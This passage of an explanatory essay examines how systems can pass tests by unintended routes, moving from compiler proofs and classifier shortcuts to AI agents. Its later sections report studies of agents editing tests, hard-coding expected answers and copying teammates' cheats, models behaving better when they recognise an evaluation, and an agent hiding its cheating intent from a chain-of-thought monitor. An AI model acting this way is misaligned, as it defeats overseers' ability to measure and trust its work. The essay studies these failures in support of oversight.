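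CompCert had errors too, but they lay outside the proof. One program tested whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but CompCert's compiled code evaluated it as false. The team traced this and five similar bugs to a part of the compiler that its developers had not verified. Two other bugs occurred because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an invalid instruction, though the next tool in the chain rejected it.

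Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the verified part of CompCert that optimises programs, although they found bugs in that part of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find a mistranslation. This is good evidence that the compiler behaves as the theorem states. It is not evidence about timing, because Csmith's programs print a summary of their results and the team compared only what the programs printed. The tests would not have detected a compiler that preserved every output but leaked keys through timing.

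CompCert broke constant-time code. On a 32-bit processor, its compiled code compared the upper halves of two 64-bit numbers first and the lower halves only if necessary, like the routine that stops at the first mismatch. CompCert also added a branch when converting certain whole numbers to floating-point form, because the x86 processor has no single instruction for that conversion. Neither change affects any output, so neither conflicts with the theorem.

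### A proof that includes the procedure

To cover timing, Barthe and colleagues first added a record of leakage to what counts as observable, alongside the sequence of inputs and outputs. The record lists, in order, the result of each condition a run tests and the address of each memory access and function call. A program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same record, even when their secrets differ.

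Suppose the two routines for comparing codes are given the same visitor's guess while the secret code changes. The routine that stops early leaves a short record if the first byte is wrong and a longer one if the first mismatch is at the tenth byte, so it fails the definition. The routine that reads everything visits the same 16 positions whatever the code is and never branches on the result of a comparison, so its record is always the same.

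The team could not simply extend CompCert's existing proof to cover this definition, because that proof matched one run of the source with one run of the compiled program, whereas the constant-time property relates two runs of the same program. They therefore developed new proof methods that reused as much of the old proof as possible. They also changed the compiler so that on x86 it no longer added branches of its own and could use conditional moves, then proved in Coq that each stage of the modified compiler preserves the constant-time property.

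If the source program is constant-time, the compiled one is too. The theorem rules out what Clang did to Kyber, where the compiler introduced a branch on a secret bit. Compilation does not fix a source program that already leaks, so the routine that stops early would still stop early.

A proof covers only the properties in its specification. CompCert's first theorem did not cover whether the compiled program used the source's method, just as the TimSort proof did not cover sorting. But once cryptographers knew which features of the method mattered, Barthe and colleagues could state them as precisely as any fact about outputs, and prove them.

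Their record of leakage omits how long each instruction takes, but *KyberSlash* (2024) recovered Kyber keys from division instructions whose duration depended on a secret. It also omits speculative execution, in which a processor starts on instructions before it is certain that the program needs them. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to speculative execution for a small experimental compiler. *Secure Compilation of Constant-Resource Programs* (Barthe, Blazy and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up paper on CompCert's method, makes the list of leaks a setting in the definition, so that researchers can replace one list with another.

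Few cryptographic programs benefit from these proofs so far. Geimer and Maurice report that programmers rarely use verified compilers, which support fewer processors and produce slower code than GCC and LLVM. The security company Trail of Bits has tried to add similar protection to LLVM. Its *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a way for programmers to mark an operation that must stay constant-time, so that every later stage of the compiler does not change its method. Programmers can then state the requirement that was only implicit in the Kyber code, but without a proof like CompCert's they still have to trust that each stage respects it.

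## Sentence classifiers with equal scores and different rules

The people who found the faults in TimSort and Kyber could read the code. A trained network's rule isn't written in code, so researchers look for inputs on which two possible rules give different answers and see which answer the network gives. A 2019 study did this for the task of natural language inference and posed the problem for learned language systems.

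In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor", though the premise contains every word of both. A system that answered "entailment" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis would get the first pair right and the second wrong.

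The word-overlap rule is a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on the available data for reasons unrelated to the task. It ignores word order, the only difference between the two hypotheses.

### A test set on which the rules disagree

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks trained on the MNLI dataset were using this shortcut. Each of its 392,702 training pairs is labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. They found 2,158 pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis and the label is entailment, and only 261 with the same overlap but a different label. The shortcut is right on 89% of the training pairs it applies to. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise only, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A network could handle those with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever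 the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks.

The team then built a test set called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 pairs for each. The premise always contains every word of the hypothesis, so the word-overlap rule gives "entailment" for all 30,000 pairs. This is correct for exactly half of them, because 15 templates produce entailment and 15 do not.

Some of the pairs also test narrower versions of the shortcut. Under one version, a premise implies any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply that the actor danced. Under another, a premise implies any complete clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply that the artist slept. The team chose words that make sense in either order and avoided pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", because a network could reject the second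 sentence as absurd without working out what the first one implies.

They tested four models. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN receives each sentence with its grammatical structure marked. BERT is a transformer that Google had trained on a large body of text, and the team fine-tuned it (trained it further) on MNLI. All four scored at least 93% on each group of HANS pairs where the answer was entailment. The table shows their MNLI scores and their scores on HANS pairs where the answer was not entailment. Guessing between the two answers would score 50% on HANS.

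| Model | MNLI test | Word overlap | Unbroken stretch | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The shortcuts would produce these scores, but this evidence comes only from outputs. The case is strongest for DA, which has no information about word order and so cannot tell "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor". BERT did not always follow the word-overlap rule. It scored 0% when subject and object changed places, but 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor".

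People also found HANS harder than MNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment or not, so the shortcut doesn't explain their mistakes.

BERT had enough capacity to do well on HANS, since it scored 100% after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to its training data. They then left some kinds of pair out of the extra data to see whether BERT had learned a general rule. When the extra data included passive sentences only where the answer was entailment, BERT scored 0% on passives where it was not. When they reversed this, BERT scored 0% on passives where the answer was entailment. It had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to give every passive premise the same label. A perfect HANS score after training on HANS-like pairs is therefore poor evidence that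 a network has learned the intended rule.

### One hundred copies of the same model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. Every copy started with the same BERT weights and trained on the same examples. The only differences were the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that chooses a label. A random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, determined both.

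The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 MNLI pairs they had not trained on. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. They varied much more on HANS. The table covers the five kinds of word-overlap pair where the answer is not entailment.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
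| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

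A developer who trained one copy could not have known from its MNLI score whether it would get two thirds of the subject-object swaps right or none. The copies used different rules, and none used the rule the designers wanted. Even the best copy had not mastered the grammar, since no copy scored above 55% on the five kinds together.

The last row covers sentences like the one about the doctor and the actor, and every copy failed on them. Comparing copies can show that training allowed more than one rule, but it cannot reveal a mistake that all the copies share.

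### Why training does not choose between the rules

If two rules give the same answers on the training examples, they have the same training error, so the objective does not favor either. Which rule the network ends up with then depends on things nobody chose for that purpose, such as the starting weights, the order of the examples and the kinds of rule the network learns most easily.

If each setting of the weights is a location in a landscape and the error is its height, training moves downhill to the bottom of a valley. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study by Juneja and colleagues of the same 100 copies. The copies that did relatively well on word-overlap pairs lay in a different valley from those that treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Both valleys had about equally low error on MNLI, so a small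 difference early in training could decide which one a copy ended up in.

Ordinary testing has the same weakness. If two rules disagree on 0.1% of inputs, the chance that 1,000 independent random test items include none of those inputs is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. It takes about 3,000 items to bring that chance below 5%. HANS avoids the problem because the word-overlap rule and the right rule disagree on half its pairs. The chance that ten random HANS pairs include no disagreement is 1 in 1,024.

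Even when a test includes the decisive items, there may be too few to change the score noticeably. The 261 exceptions in MNLI are about one training pair in 1,500. If exceptions are equally common among the 9,815 test pairs, the test contains six or seven. A copy that got them all wrong would lose only 0.07 percentage points, while the copies' scores were spread over 1.2 points for other reasons. The developer would have to look at those pairs separately, and would already have to suspect the shortcut to know which ones they were.

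### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argued that this problem affects machine learning in general. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do about equally well on new data from the same source as the training data.

Their simplest example uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. The model has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the first weeks of data can be used to estimate only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.6 and D = 2.5, so both settings fit the early data equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at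 the peak with the first setting, and about 6% with the second. A program that fits the model to early data will return one or the other depending on where it starts its search.

The team found the same pattern in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, changing only the seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs only weakly predicted its score on the altered images. A larger network trained on far more data was more accurate, but its accuracy still varied more on altered images than on ordinary ones.

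They also trained 100 copies of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The copies' judgments had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human scores. The team then measured how strongly each copy associated professions with women or men. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The performance of ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera they had not trained on than on the standard test.

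D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. In such a conflict, the predictor with the best test score has to rely on a misleading feature, so every copy would probably fail in the same way. When the process is underspecified, a good predictor may score as well as a bad one, and the random seed determines which one the developers get. This is partly encouraging, because developers may be able to get a better rule without giving up accuracy. But they first have to test for the behaviour they want, because the ordinary score doesn't measure it.

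### Chest X-rays and the letters on the film

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they had learned. Their first dataset, modelled on those of the earlier studies, combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. A network could separate the two groups by identifying each image's source, without using any information from the lungs.

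The team measured performance by the chance that a network gives a random COVID-19 image a higher score than a random image without the disease. Guessing gives 0.5. The networks scored above 0.99 on new images from the training source, but 0.70 or 0.76 on images from other hospitals, depending on which of two datasets they had trained on. They therefore lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The second dataset came from a single region of Spain, and the team had expected it to contain fewer shortcuts.

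A drop like this suggests a shortcut but doesn't show what it is, so the team edited the images. X-rays carry letters marking the patient's left or right side, and the lettering style differed between the sources. When the team moved the marker from a COVID-19 image to an image without the disease, the network's estimate of the odds of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The reverse swap lowered the estimate for the COVID-19 image but did not change its classification, so the network must have used other features too. Some of these may have been real signs of disease, since the team's maps of influential areas sometimes highlighted the lungs.

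DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at another hospital, the usual safeguard against such shortcuts, can miss some of them. In both datasets, the position of the patient's shoulders differed in a similar way between COVID-19 images and the rest, so a network that relied on it would have kept some of its accuracy at the new hospitals. Shortcuts may therefore also account for some of the 0.70 or 0.76.

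Better data can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast between COVID-19 images and others. It found them in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, as the Spanish images did.

### Whether a shortcut that keeps working does any harm

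A hospital that wants accurate predictions might not care how a network makes them, and this objection is sound if the inputs never change. DeGrave grants part of this in an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). A network might detect from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and predict a higher chance of COVID-19 because the disease is more common in older people. He says this shortcut is "not wrong per se". The word-overlap rule similarly does little harm on sentences like those in MNLI, where its known exceptions affect the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

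The usual reply is that inputs change, sometimes because people start using the system. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous, so the ink was a good predictor in the training images. But the network was supposed to help doctors make that judgment, so it would be used on images that no one had marked yet, where the shortcut wouldn't work.

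Steady average accuracy can also hide which patients the errors affect. A network that relies on age might keep its score for years while missing the disease in young patients. A hospital can rely safely on a shortcut only if it knows what the shortcut is. If it doesn't know that a network responds to the letters on the film, it won't think to retest the network when the X-ray department changes the letters. A shortcut can be acceptable for a stated use, but someone has to check that the conditions for it still hold, and the test score doesn't show what those conditions are.

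DeGrave thought these networks were rarely or never used clinically, so the harm in the case of COVID-19 was probably small. But the shortcuts wasted a lot of research. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names them as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable models.

### Language models since 2025

Ordinary fine-tuning still produces the word-overlap shortcut in BERT. *UNMASK* (2026) trained BERT with three seeds, and it scored an average of 9.5% on word-overlap pairs where the answer is not entailment, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between seeds. The best correction method the paper compared raised the average to 55.5%, but it also raised the standard deviation to 18.5 points. Seven years after HANS appeared, researchers could weaken the shortcut in this model but not reliably remove it.

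*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) gave fine-tuned models a graph of each sentence's meaning, including who did what to whom. Without the graphs, the models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs, although that answer is correct for only half of them. The figure rose to 98.3% when the graphs replaced the text. When the models received both, they shifted towards "not entailment", even for pairs that share many words, but this new bias was no closer to the right rule.

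Newer chat models can attempt the task from instructions and a few examples, without fine-tuning. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, scored 52.3% on HANS. This is hardly better than chance, but it does not prove that the model used a shortcut, because guessing and always answering "entailment" both score about 50%. The researchers found attention heads that help the model connect a word to a distant part of the sentence, as in "Which doctor did the actor pay?". Multiplying the activations of those heads by 1.5 raised the HANS score to 54.9%. The gain is small, but it suggests that the model had some grammatical information it was not fully using.

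Models may also rely on word overlap outside HANS. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could draw inferences from metaphors. They tended to do better when the two sentences in a pair shared more words, and the study concludes that overlap may explain their strong scores. But this is a correlation, and pairs with less overlap may be harder for other reasons. To distinguish these explanations, a test would have to keep the overlap fixed and change the answer, as HANS does.

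BERT and Gemma 3 1B are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so their scores do not show whether those models take the same shortcut. A high HANS score from a leading model would not show this either, because the pairs have been public since 2019 and may be in its training data, and BERT needed only 30,000 similar examples to get every pair right. A convincing test would need new kinds of sentences for which the shortcut and the right rule give different answers.

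## AI agents that pass a test by an unintended route

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and editing files. Unlike a sentence classifier, which can only read two sentences and return a label, an agent can often access the test itself. It may find the expected answers or change the program that checks its work, which raises its score even though it has not done what the designers wanted.

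METR, a nonprofit research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It got three very different results and considered none of them robust (METR, 2026).

### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. If a model completed nearly all the one-hour tasks, half the eight-hour tasks and few of the longer ones, its horizon would be eight hours of human work. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the figure does not measure how long the model can keep running.

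METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's overall result depended on how METR scored the cheating runs.

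| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. The third figure is far above the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure, since the longest of them take a person about a day.

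The standard method counts a run as a failure if METR detects cheating, even if the model could have completed the task honestly. It also counts any cheating that METR missed as success. METR does not describe in its post how it detected the cheating, though OpenAI had given it access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

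### How training can reward the wrong route

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, an automatic test scores the result as a proxy for success at the task, and the training program adjusts the agent's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an agent has to write a program that sums numbers and can open the file of expected answers, it can get full marks by calculating the sums or by copying the answers. Both receive the same reward, so training may strengthen either behaviour.

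Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is older than language models. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a 1998 program that evolved ways of landing an aircraft in a simulator. It got a perfect score by applying a force so large that the number overflowed and became zero. Overflow also caused the error in the summing formula.

Reward hacking resembles the shortcuts that classifiers learn, but an agent can look for a shortcut during the test. Its designers also have more evidence of how it passed, because they can read the record of commands it ran.

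### Tests that contradict the instructions

On an ordinary task, it can take an expert hours to decide whether an agent passed honestly. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks that can't be passed honestly. Suppose the instructions ask for the sum from 1 to n, but one test requires 5,051 for n = 100. The right answer is 5,050, so a correct program fails. An agent can pass only by departing from the instructions, for example by hard-coding 5,051 for n = 100 or by editing the test.

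The team altered 103 self-contained programming puzzles from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from another benchmark, SWE-bench. They used a language model to write two versions of each task's tests, one with a single expected value changed and one with an added check that contradicted an existing one. For the repairs, they kept only the tasks where both the known correct solution and the untouched program failed the altered tests.

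Agents could read and edit the tests and submit several times, with feedback after each failure. Their instructions were to not modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the specification.

GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the repairs with a changed value, but only 2.9% of the puzzles with one. It passed 54% of the repairs with contradictory checks, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. Models that did better on the original tasks generally cheated more, but Anthropic's newer models cheated less than its older Claude Sonnet 3.7. On the repairs with contradictory checks, the Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 often left the tests alone and wrote code that behaved differently when tested.

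Small changes to the set-up had large effects. The table gives cheating rates on tasks with contradictory checks.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| A way to stop and ask for human help | Repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
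| A way to stop and ask for human help | Repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions instead of one | Repairs | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, though agents could still write code to fit them.

Some of the highest rates may have an innocent explanation. The loosest instructions told the agent both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so an agent that passed may have given priority to the tests. This explanation doesn't apply to the strict instructions, which said what to do if the two conflicted. *ImpossibleBench* also cannot measure how often agents cheat when an honest solution exists. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) makes this distinction and describes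 its own tasks as measuring unnecessary cheating.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the benchmark but dropped 54 of the 348 repair tasks with a changed value and 66 of the 348 with contradictory checks. In these tasks, the alteration had broken the test file, sometimes so badly that it would not compile. The original rates for repairs are therefore less exact than they look, though broken files are unlikely to explain the large effect of letting GPT-5 ask for help.

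Zhong and colleagues also asked two language models to identify cheating in records of the agents' work. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the repairs. In one case they missed, the agent had been asked to stop a program from using outdated settings. It kept giving those settings priority, as the altered test required, and justified this as backward compatibility. The team could not tell whether the agent had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. METR's standard method depends on judging such cases correctly.

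### Later models

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) looked for cheating on ordinary benchmarks by having language models review the records of 3,810 passing runs. A run counted as a violation only if the record showed how the agent had bypassed the task, that it had done so knowingly, and that this was relevant to the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software repairs, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. In many of these cases, the benchmark's reference solution was accessible to the agent.

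The models ran under different conditions, so these rates are not directly comparable. A model that stops cheating may also fail tasks it used to pass, and those tasks then drop out of the calculation. Those dropped tasks explain little of the fall for Anthropic's models, because Fable 5's violation rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

A model that has stopped using the shortcuts in SWE-Bench Pro may still tend to take shortcuts in other tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and seven agents took them in 21% to 76% of runs. Telling the agents to produce valid results lowered the average by only about six percentage points. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers mathematics, office work and other fields as well as coding, found that the frontier models it tested still had a strong tendency to cheat.

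*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) adapted the method of *ImpossibleBench* to teams of agents. Each programming problem had one faulty test, and the instructions forbade writing code to get past it. GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, broke this rule in 7% of cases when it worked alone. That rose to 44% (30 of 68 cases), still working alone, when Vaid added a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When the agents could also see one piece of cheating code that a teammate had submitted and the system had accepted, the rate was 96%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

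GPT-5.6 Luna had the same weights in every setting, so a low rate in one setting is weak evidence about the rate in another, even if the settings differ by only a sentence. Vaid concludes that tests of leading models should let agents see one another's graded work.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

Developers also test models for deception and other harmful behaviour, but a passing score on these tests is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside them. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

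In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, published a study that looked in models' chains of thought for signs that they were aware of being evaluated. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by an Apollo researcher, describes how researchers compared early and late versions of a model from an experimental reinforcement learning run and found that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Some of the training meant to make models behave better also at least doubled the rate.

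Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed the model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it. Some of the model's good behaviour in the tests therefore depended on recognising that they were tests.

The model's text does not always show what the model has recognised. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) followed up the study with a wider category, "metagaming", which covers reasoning about how training, tests and oversight work. OpenAI reports that by the end of the experimental run this reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in a test. A model could also recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewarded obeying dangerous instructions, so evaluation awareness can make a model's results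 worse as well as better.

A model might also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it, so researchers have begun to look at activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this for six open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, using 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues. They told the model in one prompt of each pair that it was talking to a real user, and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activations between the two as a direction inside the network, then scored new prompts by how far the resulting activations lay along it.

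The score separated real conversations from test questions better than chance in every model. At the best layer, it ranked a random pair correctly more than 70% of the time. But a second language model found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions. The score also barely predicted which answers would mention a test. When the team pushed activations towards the "evaluator" end of the direction, models generally mentioned tests more often, so the direction has some influence on the text.

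This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Benchmark questions differ from real conversations in style and subject, and the internal score may partly reflect those differences. A network can also contain information about its input that doesn't affect its behavior.

Anthropic has tested for such an effect in its own models. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more likely to cooperate with harmful requests, while most other results changed little. The model may behave worse when it does not detect a test. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises a harmful request, in which case it might be just as suspicious in real use.

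For the later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated how often awareness of being tested appeared in the model's activations and how often it appeared in the model's text. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card, gives both estimates for turns in the company's behavioural tests.

| Signs that the model recognised a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
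| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The activations showed clear signs of evaluation awareness in 6.8% of turns, and the text mentioned a test in fewer than one in twenty of those. A monitor that read only the text would have missed nearly all of them, but it would have caught some turns that the internal method missed, so neither method catches every case. In June 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 again described rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models had.

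Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of 8%, which is close to 10%. If it recognises 95% of them, they will measure 0.5%. Running more tests of the same kind would make that figure more precise without correcting it.

McCoy and colleagues exposed the word-overlap shortcut by writing sentences on which it gave the wrong answer. With evaluation awareness, testers would need a real task to distinguish a model that behaves as intended from one that does so only when it detects a test, but they can only imitate real tasks. Even if they make the imitation more realistic, they still need to know whether the model believed it. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model referred to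 being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### The search for a planted objective

If behaviour in tests is unreliable, investigators need another way to find out what a model has learned. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what it was.

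The objective was to get high ratings from reward models, the networks that rate a language model's answers during training, even where those ratings are mistaken. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described such mistakes, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. It went on to exploit others it had seen only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal the objective.

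Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, wrote prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often label. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

The result shows that an audit can succeed, but not that access to the weights made the difference. The fourth team also lacked the training data, which contained documents describing the mistakes that the model exploited. Developers would have no such documents to find if an objective had arisen by accident. With only four teams, one team's skill or luck could also have affected the outcome.

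In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for one country's interests, and not to confess to it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the human teams. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

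The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which used another language model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0% without access to activations. Tools that used activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models trained most effectively not to confess.

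The investigating agent struggled partly because it made poor use of what the tools found. One model, like the agents in *ImpossibleBench*, wrote programs tailored to the tests when a problem was impossible. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests, a good clue, but the investigating agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed it up. In another case, sparse autoencoders raised the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but two of the prompting tools reached 15 in 16.

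### Whether better tests would be enough

*AuditBench* is good evidence for putting effort into better tests. Its prompting tools, which need no theory of what an activation means, outperformed its tools for examining a model's internals. Tests also measure what the system does, which is what users care about.

Many faults in existing tests can be repaired. Luo and colleagues did so in three cases by removing the agents' access to protected information, running new attempts and examining every pass. No agent reached the information in the new attempts, and all the passes were legitimate. The new attempts were necessary because some of the team's earlier repairs had blocked one route to the information but left another open. This work relied on records of what the agents did, which are evidence of how they reached their results even though the records come from outside the network.

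Better tests are less effective against a model that behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Training can make this harder to detect. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read an agent's chain of thought and the training penalised signs of cheating. Under strong training pressure, the agent kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in the text. Whether or not written reasoning generally reports a model's real method, it is clearly poor evidence of that method when training has shaped it to satisfy a monitor.

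METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra committed no violations on SWE-Bench Pro, which is consistent with an improvement in the model, but the benchmark cannot show how far that improvement extends to other tasks.

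Internal evidence could help here, but researchers have to check their internal tools against models whose behaviour they already know, and for now those are mostly models with planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training, so success on *AuditBench* may not carry over. For now, activations are probably best used to check a specific doubt about a test, as Anthropic did when it suppressed evaluation awareness and repeated its tests. Developers can also watch what models do in real use. According to METR, several incidents came to light because OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of the model.

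Outsiders can do little of this without the developer's help. METR thinks that ruling out better concealment would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which evaluators usually do not get before a release. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its post before publication. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on information the company had not made public.

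## Two networks that learned modular addition

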